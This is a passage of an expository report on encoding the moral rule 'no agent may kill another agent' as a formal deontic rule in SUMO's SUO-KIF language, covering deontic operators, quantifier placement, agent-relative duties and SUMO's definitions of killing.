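# Writing a Prohibition on Killing Other Agents as a Formal Deontic Rule

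## What a formal ontology and a deontic operator are

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. A formal ontology is a set of named categories and relations, with logical axioms that fix their meanings. A computer needs something of both to reason about a moral or legal rule. The logic supplies a deontic operator, a symbol for "it is forbidden that", and the ontology supplies a vocabulary for whatever the rule forbids. Before a program can use the rule "no agent may kill another agent", someone has to specify what killing is, who the agents are, and how the word "may" works logically.

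Deontic logic and formal ontology developed separately. Philosophers had noticed by the fourteenth century that "must" and "may" behave much like "necessary" and "possible", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*. Ernst Mally published an early symbolic system in 1926, but it had a serious fault, which was that it made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. Georg Henrik von Wright restarted the subject in 1951, using the logic of necessity as his model. Formal ontologies came later, out of artificial intelligence research, where in the mid-1990s people began to see a collection of defined concepts as valuable in itself, largely regardless of which program used it.

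### Ontologies in computing

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is. In computing, an ontology is an inventory, written in a formal language, of the categories a program needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, a computer scientist cares less about whether a category really exists than about whether it is useful in computation. Such inventories are meant to prevent different programmers from using the same label for different things, and to prevent a label's meaning from slowly changing as the code grows.

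Each axiom narrows the meaning of a term by ruling out some readings. A program that stores only the word "letter" cannot distinguish a piece of mail from a character of the alphabet. An axiom that every letter has a sender excludes characters of the alphabet but not parcels, so a careful author keeps adding axioms until the remaining readings are close enough for the job.

Ontologies differ in how general they are. A domain ontology covers one subject, such as drugs or airports. An upper ontology covers concepts that many subjects share, such as physical and abstract things, objects, events, attributes and relations. Killing and agency come up in law, medicine, warfare and fiction, so a rule about them mostly uses terms from an upper ontology.

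Ontologies also differ in their logical language. The simplest are bare hierarchies of categories. Description logics, which are popular in web technology, can express more, and queries in them always finish. First-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if", can express still more, but the search for a proof may run forever when none exists. The prohibition on killing needs at least first-order logic, since it relates two agents and an event and generalizes over all of them.

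### SUMO and its language

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, is a large open ontology with terms for killing, agents and norms. Ian Niles and Adam Pease built it at the company Teknowledge by merging existing ontologies that had no licensing restrictions, and offered it to a standards group of the engineering association IEEE. Their paper *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* reported that it had 654 terms and 2,351 assertions in July 2001. The project's home page, Ontology Portal's *Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO)*, now lists about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, including all the domain ontologies. The counts depend on which files a user loads. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Knowledge base statistics* (2026) lists 15,784 terms and 218,952 axioms for one installation in May 2026. Nearly all of those axioms were facts without variables, while 7,575 were rules, of which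 106 were deontic.

Everything in SUMO descends from a single category, Entity. Entity divides into Physical, for whatever has a position in space and time, and Abstract, for the rest. Physical divides into Object, such as a letter, and Process, such as posting a letter. Niles and Pease report a heated debate over this last division, because some philosophers hold that objects are just very slow processes. They kept the two separate, partly so that they could incorporate existing theories of each.

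SUMO's authors write it in a language called SUO-KIF, in which every expression stands in brackets with its operator or relation first. Two statements about a woman named Ann might look like this:

```
(instance Ann Human)
(subclass Human Animal)
```

Ann is an individual, and Human and Animal are classes. The relation `instance` links an individual to a class it belongs to, and `subclass` links a class to a wider one. In *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory*, Brown, Pease and Urban (2023) interpret `instance` as set membership and `subclass` as set inclusion. Under this interpretation, these lines imply that Ann is an animal, because she is in the set of humans and that set lies inside the set of animals. Other relations connect individuals directly, as in `(likes Ann Bob)`.

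Rules have variables, which begin with a question mark. Here is a harmless one from a 2001 snapshot of SUMO, on the page for the relation `patient`, University of Ottawa's *patient*:

```
(=>
  (and
    (instance ?ACT Drinking)
    (patient ?ACT ?FOOD))
  (attribute ?FOOD Liquid))
```

The arrow `=>` means "if ... then". In English, the rule is that if ?ACT is an event of drinking, and ?FOOD is what someone drinks in that event, then ?FOOD is liquid. A conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the rule would hold even if nobody ever drank anything. Likewise, an axiom about killing does not imply that any killing occurs.

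The drinking rule has no word for "all", and yet it covers all acts and all drinks. That is a convention of the language. Pease (2004), in *Standard Upper Ontology Knowledge Interchange Format*, the manual for SUO-KIF, explains that a variable without a quantifier in an assertion stands for everything, as if `forall` stood at the very front of the formula. (In a question put to the system, the same bare variable means "is there any?") The other quantifier is `exists`, for "there is at least one". Their order matters a good deal. Pease's example is friendship:

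```
(forall (?X) (exists (?SOMEONE) (friend ?SOMEONE ?X)))
(exists (?SOMEONE) (forall (?X) (friend ?SOMEONE ?X)))
```

The two lines contain the same words in a different order. The top line means that everyone has a friend, perhaps a different one each, while the bottom line means that one person is a friend to everyone.

Each relation in SUMO comes with a declaration of what may fill its places, and these declarations can also change what a rule covers. For instance, the first place of `patient` takes a Process. Brown and colleagues turn the declarations into extra conditions on the variables when they translate a SUMO formula for a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a statement from given axioms. A rule that seems to be about everything may therefore cover only the things its relations allow, and someone who reads the formula without the declarations will not notice.

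In logic, two different variables can stand for the same thing. If `(likes ?X ?Y)` holds for every ?X and ?Y, then Ann likes herself as well as Bob. Even two names may belong to one individual unless an axiom rules this out. The English word "another" implies that two people are different, but a formula needs the explicit condition `(not (equal ?X ?Y))`. For example, SUMO has an axiom that the agent of a transfer is not equal to the thing the agent transfers.

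### Actions as events

How should one write "Ann posts a letter"? The obvious way is a relation between Ann and the letter. SUMO's way is to treat the posting as a thing in its own right and to attach the participants to it. With an invented class Posting and a name for the letter, the sentence becomes:

```
(exists (?E)
  (and
    (instance ?E Posting)
    (agent ?E Ann)
    (patient ?E Letter1)))
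```

"Ann posts the letter" can be written as "there is an event, it is a posting, Ann is its agent, and the letter is its patient." This is longer than a two-argument relation between Ann and the letter, but it leaves room for more detail. If Ann posts the letter in Lisbon at noon, we can add one line for the place and another for the time, and the original formula still follows when we drop those lines. Events also fall into classes, so a fact about postings in general applies to postings by registered mail. Killing is one of SUMO's event classes and has its own axioms.

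Linguists call `agent` and `patient` case roles. Ontology Portal's *agent* entry defines an agent in SUMO as an active determinant of the process, "with or without voluntary intention", and gives the example of Eve biting an apple. So if Ann knocks a letter off the table with her elbow, she can be the agent of that event, just as if she had thrown it. The patient role is broader, and the University of Ottawa's snapshot defines it as a participant that may be moved, said or experienced. The patient need not change, so when Billy likes the beer, the beer is the patient.

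Neither role implies moral standing. Philosophers use "moral agent" for a being that can have duties and be at fault for breaking them, and "moral patient" for a being that others can wrong. Letter1 is a patient in the grammatical sense, but nobody can wrong it. The overlap in terms is unfortunate because a rule about killing involves both senses.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

So far the tools describe only what happens. Deontic logic adds operators that turn a description into a norm. Write φ for "Ann posts the letter". Then Oφ means that it is obligatory that Ann posts the letter, Pφ that it is permitted, and Fφ that it is forbidden. One operator is enough to define the other two:

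| Operator | Reading | Definition | Condition on the ideal worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oφ | it is obligatory that φ | basic | φ holds in all of them |
| Pφ | it is permitted that φ | ¬O¬φ | φ holds in at least one |
| Fφ | it is forbidden that φ | O¬φ | φ holds in none |

The sign ¬ means "not", and its position changes the meaning of a formula. O¬φ is a ban, which here means that Ann must not post the letter. ¬Oφ means only that she has no duty to post it, so she may leave it on the table. It does not settle whether she may post it, and she is free to do either only if ¬O¬φ also holds. The English "may not" can hide this difference, since "Ann may not post it" is sometimes a ban and sometimes a guess about what Ann will do. The phrase "no agent may" is clear enough, because it denies a permission. That denial, ¬Pφ, is ¬¬O¬φ, which reduces to O¬φ, or Fφ.

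The last column of the table gives the usual interpretation, which logicians borrowed from the study of necessity. Relative to any possible world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everyone in them meets every obligation that holds in the first world. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontic logic calls these worlds acceptable.) Something is obligatory if and only if it is true in every ideal world. If Ann ought to post the letter, she posts it in all of them.

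The actual world need not be among the ideal ones. Obligation therefore differs from necessity. Whatever is necessary is true, but Oφ is compatible with ¬φ because people break rules. A program that holds the formula for "killing is forbidden" must not infer that no one kills. If it also has a report that Ann has killed Bob, it can conclude that a violation has occurred.

Standard deontic logic, the basic modal logic of obligation, is built on this picture. It adds a few principles to ordinary propositional logic, three of which matter most for the prohibition on killing.

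Logicians call the first K and write it O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). Suppose it ought to be that if Ann posts the letter, she puts a stamp on it. Suppose also that she ought to post it. Then she ought to put a stamp on it, because in every ideal world the conditional is true and Ann posts the letter, so the letter has a stamp.

The principle D is Oφ → ¬O¬φ. If Ann ought to post the letter, she has no duty not to post it. Obligations therefore never conflict outright, and whatever is obligatory is also permitted. D requires at least one ideal world. If there were none, every sentence would count as true in every ideal world, so Ann would have both a duty to post the letter and a duty not to. Moral philosophers are more likely to contest D than the other two principles, because it excludes genuine dilemmas by logic alone.

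The third is closure under entailment: if φ entails ψ, then Oφ entails Oψ. "Ann posts the letter before noon" entails "Ann posts the letter", so if she ought to post it before noon, she ought to post it. Closure follows from K and the further rule that every theorem of the logic is obligatory. If φ → ψ is a theorem, then so is O(φ → ψ), and Oφ → Oψ follows by K. The further rule looks odd because it makes it obligatory that Ann either posts the letter or does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as mostly a technical convenience that gives the system the familiar mathematics of other modal logics.

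For prohibitions, closure runs in the opposite direction. If φ entails ψ, then ¬ψ entails ¬φ, so O¬ψ entails O¬φ, which means that Fψ entails Fφ. A ban on posting the letter is therefore also a ban on posting it before noon. In the same way, a general ban on killing covers killing by poison without mentioning poison, provided the ontology has an axiom that makes poisoning someone to death a killing, and the axiom holds in the ideal worlds as well as in ours. Much of the rule's moral content is therefore in the definitions, where readers may not think to look for it.

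Xavier Parent, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2021), avoids the name "standard deontic logic" because it wrongly suggests that everyone still accepts the framework as the standard. Parent's more substantial point is that the system sorts worlds only into good and bad, so it cannot rank one violation below another. This limitation underlies some of the system's well-known paradoxes. It is still the system that most people learn first and compare the others with.

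SUMO and standard deontic logic do not fit together quite as neatly as one would like. In SUMO a modal claim takes the form of a label on a whole formula, through a relation called `modalAttribute`. Brown and colleagues quote an axiom of this kind about necessity:

```
(=>
  (modalAttribute ?FORMULA Necessity)
  (modalAttribute ?FORMULA Possibility))
```

Replacing necessity with obligation and possibility with permission gives Oφ → Pφ, which is D again. But a relation that takes a whole formula as its argument goes beyond first-order logic, and the 2023 translation left such formulas out. Brown and colleagues planned to interpret them later using possible worlds, with a separate set of worlds for each modality. Without an interpretation like that, "obligation" is only a label in a theorem prover, and K and closure do not apply to it unless someone adds them as axioms.

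There is also a difference in meaning. The 2001 snapshot of the University of Ottawa's page *Obligation* defines obligations as propositions that an agent is required, by some authority, to make true. The operator O includes neither an agent nor an authority. It attaches to a sentence, and many logicians read it impersonally, as "it ought to be the case that". The difference is barely noticeable with "Ann posts the letter". It is clearer with "Bob is alive tomorrow", which may well be something that ought to be the case without anyone in particular having a duty to bring it about.

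### The sentence to be formalized

A formula for the English sentence "no agent may kill another agent" has to specify the act, the parties, the norm and the exceptions.

To represent the act, the formal rule needs a class of killing events and criteria for membership, so that a program can tell whether Ann killed Bob or only injured him. The parties are whoever can fill the agent and patient roles, and they must be different individuals. The norm is the operator F, or O with a negation, and its position among the quantifiers needs as much care as the order of `forall` and `exists` did in the friends example. The sentence has no exceptions, so if Bob attacks Ann and she kills him to save her own life, she has broken the rule. Anyone who thinks she has done nothing forbidden would have to add an exception to the formula.

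## Writing the prohibition as a formula

In May 2022 Zar Goertzel drafted an ethics ontology in SUMO that included a sketch of a prohibition on killing. In *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, Goertzel, writing as zariuq (2022), says the aim is to define the main schools of ethics precisely within a single framework: deontology, which judges acts by rules; virtue ethics, which starts from good character; and utilitarianism, which compares the amount of good that results. A user could then add a particular set of rules or measure of utility and reason with it. Goertzel chose SUMO because its language is fairly simple and it already has thousands of concepts for describing everyday situations. Goertzel also wanted examples for theorem provers to work on, to see whether the definitions were good enough, and built one about an organ transplant.

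The draft began with moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, because it was the easiest position to define. Deontology came next because it is already based on rules. Goertzel asked whether the operators for obligation, permission and prohibition are enough for ethics or whether ethics also needs new attributes for moral good and bad, and leaned towards adding them.

Moral attributes such as "morally bad" would fit naturally under SUMO's `NormativeAttribute`. In an early SUMO file from Ontology Portal, this class covers deontic attributes as well as aesthetics and etiquette. The file separates attributes that lack an objective criterion from those whose use is broadly agreed on, and it puts the deontic ones on the objective side. Anyone who adds "morally bad" has to choose a side, which means taking a position on what moral claims are.

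For the rule about killing, though, the deontic operator seems the better choice, because "No agent may" is about what people are allowed to do. An attribute for badness would also cover Bob's death in an earthquake, which is bad even though nobody has done anything forbidden.

By the end of the draft, Goertzel thought the definitions would be cleaner if they started from a "choice point", a situation where an agent has a choice to make, because people usually judge an act against the available options. The project notes mention the prohibition on killing but give no formula for it, so the formulas below are this report's reconstruction in SUMO's vocabulary.

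### A description of the world

The simplest attempt has no deontic operator at all:

```
(1)  ∀x∀y (Agent(x) ∧ Agent(y) ∧ x ≠ y →
           ¬∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y)))
```

∀ and ∃ mean `forall` and `exists`, and ∧ means "and". Capitalized `Agent` is a class of beings, while lowercase `agent` is the role of the one who acts. In English, the formula means that if x and y are different agents, there is no event in which x kills y.

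Formula (1) is a claim about what happens, so one killing makes it false. The result is worse in a program. If a knowledge base contains (1) and a report that Ann, an agent, has killed Bob, a different agent, the two contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could derive that Bob is alive, or that Ann has never met him.

If nothing in the program states that Ann and Bob are different people, there is no contradiction. The prover can instead infer that Ann is Bob, because that is the only way for (1) to remain true, and it would reinterpret each murder in the database as a suicide in the same way.

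### A label on events

One could try to fix this by labelling the killings:

```
(2)  ∀e (Killing(e) → Forbidden(e))
```

`Forbidden` is an ordinary predicate here, like "red" or "loud", so a murder no longer causes a contradiction. If Ann kills Bob, the event is a killing and therefore forbidden, and the program can report that. The formula no longer mentions the killer and the victim, but it would be easy to add them back.

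The main problem with (2) is that it cannot label a killing that never happens, because events in SUMO are physical things that exist only if they occur. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to poison Bob, and (2) is her only rule. If she decides against it, there is no killing, and the rule is true only because its "if" part is never met. In a world without killings, "every killing is praiseworthy" would also be true. A rule like this can classify killings after they happen, but people mostly want a prohibition in order to prevent them.

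The variable could also range over merely possible events, with a predicate added for those that actually occur. The rule would then be that no possible killing may actually occur. This works, but the rule again contains "may", which now applies to the statement that an event occurs.

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of machine learning for self-driving cars, points out another difficulty with treating prohibition as a property of actions. Negation applies to sentences such as "Ann kills Bob", but an event has no negation, any more than Ann does. The definition of Fφ as O¬φ therefore has no counterpart for actions, and a program cannot infer "not killing is obligatory" from "killing is forbidden". The survey considers a combination of modal and predicate logic more promising.

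### Where the operator goes

An operator that applies to whole sentences avoids both problems, since a sentence can be about a killing that never happens and it can also be negated. But the operator has to go somewhere in the formula. One choice is to put it in front of everything:

```
(3)  F ∃x∃y∃e (Agent(x) ∧ Agent(y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧
               Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y))
```

It is forbidden that any agent kills another. Because Fφ is O¬φ, this is the same as writing O in front of (1). The O turns (1) from a false description of our world into a description of the ideal worlds, so a murder in our world no longer contradicts the formula and just means that our world is not one of them.

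Formula (3) describes how the world as a whole should be, and a world with no agents would satisfy it. If Ann kills Bob, a program can infer that something has gone wrong, but the formula does not connect the wrong to Ann any more than to Bob or to a neighbour who might have stopped her.

To get a prohibition for each person, we can move the quantifiers for the two agents out in front of F:

```
(4)  ∀x∀y (Agent(x) ∧ Agent(y) ∧ x ≠ y →
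           F ∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y)))
```

If x is Ann and y is Bob, the formula means that it is forbidden that Ann kills Bob. Swapping the names gives a ban on Bob killing Ann. Two agents therefore have two prohibitions between them, and ten agents have ninety. If Ann kills Bob, this breaks the prohibition that has her name in the agent role.

The quantifier for the event must stay behind F, where it ranges over the events in the ideal worlds. The ban therefore applies even if no killing takes place in our world. If we moved the quantifier to the front as well, it would range only over actual events, and the rule would not cover the poisoning that Ann considers and gives up.

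Position matters because O is a kind of quantifier over ideal worlds, which is how *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) defines it. A formula with both O and ∃ therefore has two quantifiers, and their order can change the meaning, as it did with the friends. Suppose Bob is drowning off a crowded beach. "It is obligatory that someone rescues Bob" means that every ideal world has a rescuer, perhaps a different one in each. "There is someone for whom it is obligatory to rescue Bob" means that a particular person, such as the lifeguard, has the duty. The first statement can be true even if no particular swimmer has the duty.

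The 2014 paper's own logic has no individuals, because a world in it is only an assignment of true or false to simple sentences. To use the rule there, a programmer has to write out the ban for each pair of agents by name, and the rule doesn't protect anyone left off the list.

### The rule in SUO-KIF

In SUMO's language, (4) looks like this:

```
(=>
  (and
    (instance ?X AutonomousAgent)
    (instance ?Y AutonomousAgent)
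    (not (equal ?X ?Y)))
  (modalAttribute
    (not
      (exists (?E)
        (and
          (instance ?E Killing)
          (agent ?E ?X)
          (patient ?E ?Y))))
    Obligation))
```

Ontology Portal's later files require the class `AutonomousAgent` in the agent role, whereas the early file has `Agent`. The bare variables ?X and ?Y have an implicit `forall` at the front of the formula, outside `modalAttribute`, as in (4). The event variable needs its own `exists`. Without it, the event variable also gets a `forall` at the front, and the rule then covers only actual events.

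SUMO uses `modalAttribute` in the same way. In the early file's example, John is obligated to give Tom something, and an `exists` inside the relation introduces the act of giving. Sigma KEE's *Legal*, a page from SUMO's browsing program, has an axiom even closer to the prohibition. If something is a US non-prescription drug, it is legal for there to be an event of buying it without a prescription. The variable for the drug is outside `modalAttribute` and the purchase is inside, just as the prohibition has the two agents outside and the killing inside.

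The formula says "obligatory that not" where one might expect `Prohibition`. The early file describes its class of deontic attributes as covering permission, obligation and prohibition, but only `Permission` and `Obligation` follow as its direct members. In a version of SUMO that also has `Prohibition`, an author could drop the `not` and use that instead. This can go badly wrong, however, if the knowledge base still contains an axiom from the early file:

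```
(=>
  (and
    (modalAttribute ?FORMULA1 ?PROP)
    (entails ?FORMULA1 ?FORMULA2))
  (modalAttribute ?FORMULA2 ?PROP))
```

This axiom applies closure under entailment to every normative attribute. That is fine for obligation, but not for prohibition, where a ban on something extends to whatever entails it, not to whatever it entails. "Ann kills Bob" entails "Ann does something", so with this axiom a ban on killing Bob would imply a ban on doing anything at all. The version with `Obligation` and `not` avoids this problem.

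Another attribute, `Law`, is a kind of obligation that a government enforces with penalties. It would suit a criminal statute, but it has unwanted consequences for a moral rule. According to an axiom in Sigma KEE, whatever has the force of law was once a legislative bill. Formula (4) applies the operator to a separate sentence for each pair of agents. A program would therefore infer that there was once a bill against Ann's killing Bob and another against Bob's killing Ann.

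The rule is also higher-order, because it uses `modalAttribute`. Higher-order rules are common in SUMO, making up 2,022 of the 7,575 rules in the installation that the Naval Postgraduate School describes. But the translation by Brown and colleagues would skip this rule.

### People who do not exist yet

Suppose Ann leaves a jar of poisoned jam in a cellar before Bob is born. Twenty years later, Bob finds the jar, eats the jam and dies. Did (4) forbid Ann from leaving the jar at the time she left it?

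Whether the ban protects Bob depends on the domain, the collection of things the quantifiers range over. If the domain contains everyone who ever lives, Bob is in it and the ban protects him from the start. If it contains only the people alive at the time, (4) has no instance about Bob on the day Ann goes down to the cellar. It gains one when he is born, but by then the jar is already on the shelf. The wider domain is the better choice for a rule meant to guide Ann.

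People who never exist in our world are a harder case. In modal logic the domain can be fixed, which means that every possible world contains the same individuals, or it can vary. If it varies, an ideal world may lack some of us and contain people who never live here. The difference decides whether the following principle is valid:

```
∀xOφ → O∀xφ
```

Logicians call ∀x Oφ → O∀x φ the Barcan formula, after Ruth Barcan, who published the version for possibility and necessity in 1946. When O means "it ought to be that" and φ is "x kills nobody", the formula means that if each of us ought to kill nobody, it ought to be that nobody kills.

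If every world contains the same individuals, "each person ought to kill nobody" always implies "it ought to be that nobody kills". Both ∀x and O mean "for every", the first over individuals and the second over ideal worlds, so with a fixed domain we can swap their order. The implication can fail when the domain varies between worlds. Suppose our world contains only Ann and Bob, and neither kills anyone in any ideal world. One of those ideal worlds might still contain a third person who does not exist in ours and who kills someone. Ann and Bob each ought to kill nobody, but "it ought to be that nobody kills" is false.

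The same example separates (3) from (4). Formula (4) has instances only for agents in our world, so it leaves the extra murderer alone, while (3) rules out every killing in an ideal world, whoever is involved. Formula (3) is therefore the stronger of the two when domains vary. (This assumes that only people who exist in a world can kill or die there, and that an agent in one world is an agent in every world where he or she exists.)

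A rule about people who never exist can be useful, even though nobody can kill them, because people plan for futures that never come about. If Ann asks what she may do in a future where she has a child, and she never has one, (4) contains no prohibition about that child. Putting a necessity operator in front of the whole of (4) includes such cases, because each possible world then has the rule for its own inhabitants. A programmer has to choose between the two versions. The extension of SUMO that Brown and colleagues sketched would make its terms depend on the world, which would allow the class of agents to differ between worlds.

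### Whose duty it is

If the domain is fixed and the same beings count as agents in every world, (3) and (4) are equivalent. But (4) was meant to give Ann a duty of her own, and it cannot do that if it means the same as a statement about the world as a whole.

By itself, "it is forbidden for there to be a killing of Ann by Bob" might express either Bob's duty not to kill Ann or Ann's duty not to get herself killed. Both names appear in the description of the event, and neither has a special connection to F. The agent role identifies the killer, and we naturally assume that the killer is also the one under the prohibition, but the logic does not contain that assumption.

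To express what someone ought to do, and not only what ought to be, the operator needs an owner, which we can write as a subscript:

```
(5)  ∀x∀y (Agent(x) ∧ Agent(y) ∧ x ≠ y →
           Fₓ ∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y)))
```

On the simplest interpretation, each agent has a separate set of ideal worlds. Ann's are the worlds in which she meets all of her own obligations, whatever other people do. Contract languages often require an obligation to have an owner from the beginning. Legalese's *SHANT* describes a legal language in which a prohibition starts with a party's name, followed by the keyword SHANT ("shall not") and the action. The party breaches the prohibition by performing that action.

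A subscript does not specify how Ann's duties relate to what she can bring about. One proposal, which the philosopher John Horty traces to Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, is that Ann ought to do something if and only if it ought to be that she does it. Horty argues against this in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), using a logic of "seeing to it that". In this logic, time branches. At any moment Ann has several choices, and each leaves open several possible histories, because the outcome also depends on chance and other people. Ann sees to it that φ if φ is true in every history that her choice leaves open.

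In Horty's counterexample, Ann has five dollars. She can keep them, or she can bet them and end up with either ten dollars or nothing. The best history is the one in which she bets and wins, so it ought to be that she bets. Yet it does not seem that Ann ought to bet, since she can choose to bet but cannot choose whether she wins.

Horty therefore compares choices instead of histories. One choice beats another if it does at least as well however chance and other people's actions turn out, and better in at least one case. Roughly, Ann ought to see to it that φ when every unbeaten choice guarantees φ. Neither betting nor keeping the money beats the other, so she has no duty to do either. Goertzel's choice points are similar in that the options come first and the moral judgement is about them.

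The meaning of a rule against killing depends heavily on where "sees to it that" goes. Suppose we forbid Ann to see to it that she kills Bob. She aims a gun at him that misfires one time in a hundred, and pulls the trigger. Her choice left open a history in which he survives, so by the definition she did not see to it that she killed him, even if he dies. If we instead require Ann to see to it that she does not kill Bob, she may not shoot at him, but she also may not drive down his street if there is even one open history in which she accidentally kills him. Neither version is what people normally mean by a ban on killing, and a usable rule would need a limit on how much risk Ann may take.

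SUMO has a simpler way to assign an obligation to an agent. SUMO's *holdsObligation* (2001) relates an agent to a type of process and means that the agent has the obligation to perform exactly one instance of it. The matching relation for rights, SUMO's *holdsRight* (2001), means that the agent has the right to perform at least one instance. The early SUMO file links each relation to `modalAttribute` with an axiom. If Ann holds an obligation to perform a type of process, then it is obligatory that there is an instance of that type with Ann as its agent. Because this axiom uses a plain `exists`, it makes at least one instance obligatory rather than exactly one.

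That axiom works in only one direction. From Ann's own obligation, a program can derive the impersonal statement "it is obligatory that Ann gives Tom something", but it cannot derive from that statement that the obligation is Ann's.

Nor do the two relations give us a prohibition. We could invent a type of process called "refraining from killing Bob" and oblige Ann to perform one instance of it. But then she could refrain on Monday, kill him on Tuesday, and still have met the obligation. We could also deny that she has a right to kill him. But the axiom for rights only leads from a right to a permission, so the absence of a right does not imply the absence of a permission. A better solution is to define a new relation, here with an invented name:

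```
(=>
  (holdsProhibition ?CLASS ?AGENT)
  (modalAttribute
    (not
      (exists (?E)
        (and
          (instance ?E ?CLASS)
          (agent ?E ?AGENT))))
    Obligation))
```

If ?CLASS is the class of killings whose victim is Bob, this formula has the right content and separately records that the prohibition is Ann's.

### What kind of thing Ann has

If Ann has a prohibition, an ontology should have a category for it. Biomedical projects have needed Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), another upper ontology, to represent such things as a surgeon's permission to operate. In *Toward a BFO-Based Deontic Ontology*, Donohue gives four candidate categories for obligations, rights and prohibitions. Donohue notes that people "have" obligations in a way that they do not have laws. In these terms, Ann's duty towards Bob is something she has because of rule (5).

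Donohue objects to treating an obligation as a quality that two people share, like a marriage. Ann's duty not to kill Bob seems to fit that description because Bob has a matching claim on her, but Donohue argues that the duty and the claim are different things, so they cannot be one shared quality. Some duties also have no claimant. The philosopher Adolf Reinach gave the example of a German law that lets people oblige their heirs to perform a service without giving anyone else a right to it.

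An obligation might instead be a role, like being a physician. Donohue calls this a category mistake, since someone can be the obliged party but nobody can be an obligation. Another objection to both proposals is that a quality or role, like a headache, cannot move from one bearer to another, whereas an obligation can. Someone who has promised to collect a friend from the airport can pass the task on to a third person.

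The argument from transfer has little force when applied to killing, because Ann cannot transfer her duty not to kill Bob to a neighbour and then be free to kill him. A category that ties a duty to its bearer may suit this prohibition even if it does not suit promises.

The remaining two candidates allow an obligation to be transferred. In the Document Acts Ontology, a social act such as signing a contract creates an obligation, which can then move between bearers much as the text of a novel can exist in any copy. But people don't acquire the duty not to kill by signing something. Donohue prefers to treat an obligation as a directive information entity, which is a piece of information that directs action and that someone issues with normative authority. SUMO's 2001 definition, in the University of Ottawa snapshot, was similar, and `Obligation` only later became an attribute of propositions.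 Both definitions mention an authority, so they fit a homicide statute better than a moral rule. If nobody issued the rule against killing, it is hard to see how Ann's duty could meet Donohue's definition.

### One killing to prevent five

Whether the prohibition is assigned to a particular agent matters in practice when one killing would prevent others. Suppose five strangers are each about to murder someone, and Ann can stop them all only by killing Bob. May she kill him?

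On the impersonal versions, (3) and (4), every outcome Ann can bring about contains at least one killing, so none is ideal. Standard deontic logic cannot rank non-ideal outcomes. A natural extension ranks them by the number of killings, but since one killing is better than five, the prohibition then requires Ann to kill Bob.

Under (5), by contrast, Ann may not kill Bob. If she does nothing, five other people break their own prohibitions, but she keeps hers. As far as this rule goes, her ideal worlds therefore include that outcome but not the one in which she kills Bob. Philosophers call duties like this agent-relative because each person has a different one. Ann's is that Ann does not kill, and Bob's is that Bob does not. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) calls them side constraints and contrasts them with the view that everyone should aim to minimize violations of rights.

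Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) raises the obvious objection. If killing is so terrible, how can it be wrong to act so that there is less of it? A common reply is that Bob has a claim against Ann that she not kill him, and she would violate it by killing him. Each of the other five has a claim against a particular attacker, so if Ann stands by, the attackers violate those claims and she does not. I don't think this would satisfy the five, who might fairly answer that they care about staying alive, not about who owes them what.

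The English sentence still supports (5). "No agent may kill another agent" means that Ann may not kill Bob, whatever other people are going to do. Someone who thinks Ann should kill Bob needs to add an exception to the rule.

In a variant of the case, the five deaths would also be Ann's doing. Yesterday she set five traps for five people, today she regrets it, and the only way to disarm them is to kill Bob. A duty to minimize her own killings would require her to kill him. Formula (5) instead forbids each of the six killings separately, and she can no longer avoid all of them.

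## What the rule counts as a killing

Formula (5) forbids Ann to be the agent of an event in the class `Killing` that has Bob as its patient, so its reach depends on which events belong to that class. In the 2001 snapshot, SUMO's *Killing* is a kind of `Destruction`. A comment in English explains that in a killing an organism causes the death of an organism, which may be itself, as in suicide. One of the axioms is about the victim. In the notation of formula (5), with two invented predicates for the times, it looks like this:

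```
∀e∀y (Killing(e) ∧ patient(e,y) →
        LivingJustBefore(y,e) ∧ DeadJustAfter(y,e))
```

So if Ann kills Bob, he is living just before the event and dead just after it. SUMO's own version builds the two times from `WhenFn`, which gives the time that an event takes up, and uses `holdsDuring` to link a time to a formula that is true then. (`holdsDuring` takes a whole formula as its argument, so the axiom is higher-order, like the rule itself.)

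The axiom is a one-way implication, so it can show that an act is not a killing but never that it is one. If Ann shoots Bob and he recovers, she has not killed him, nor has she if he had already died of a heart attack when the bullet hit him. But if a program is given the facts that Ann pushed Bob off a bridge and that he was alive before and dead afterwards, it cannot conclude that the push was a killing. A human reader could settle the matter from the English comment, but a theorem prover does not use comments.

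We can't simply reverse the implication, either. If Bob's heart happens to stop while Ann is photographing him, he is the patient of an event, alive before it and dead after it, but Ann has not killed him. Someone has to manually label the push as a killing or write an axiom about causes.

Destruction is the parent class of killing. According to SUMO's *Killing comparison table*, something is a destruction if and only if it has a patient that exists just before it and no longer exists just after. So if Bob is the only patient of a killing, he no longer exists afterward, yet he has the attribute of being dead. This is consistent only if a thing can have attributes when it does not exist. An ontology must therefore specify whether a corpse is a dead person or something the person left behind.

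In the current files, Sigma KEE's *Death* adds that every killing causes a separate event of dying, which the victim undergoes. Under an axiom in Sigma KEE's *Dead*, a death also results in an organic object, the remains, which is dead and shares a part with the organism. The living-to-dead axiom is still there, so Bob counts as dead along with his remains. The separate event of dying matters more for the prohibition, because it lets an author ask what caused it.

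### Accidents and intentions

Suppose Ann's brakes fail without warning, and her car hits and kills Bob at a crossing. Rule (5) condemns her, because SUMO counts this as a killing even though she didn't intend it. The agent role in SUMO holds "with or without voluntary intention", and the axioms for `Killing` do not mention intention either. Killing is also absent from SUMO's *IntentionalProcess table*, which includes classes such as striking, where a thinking agent has to cause the impact intentionally.

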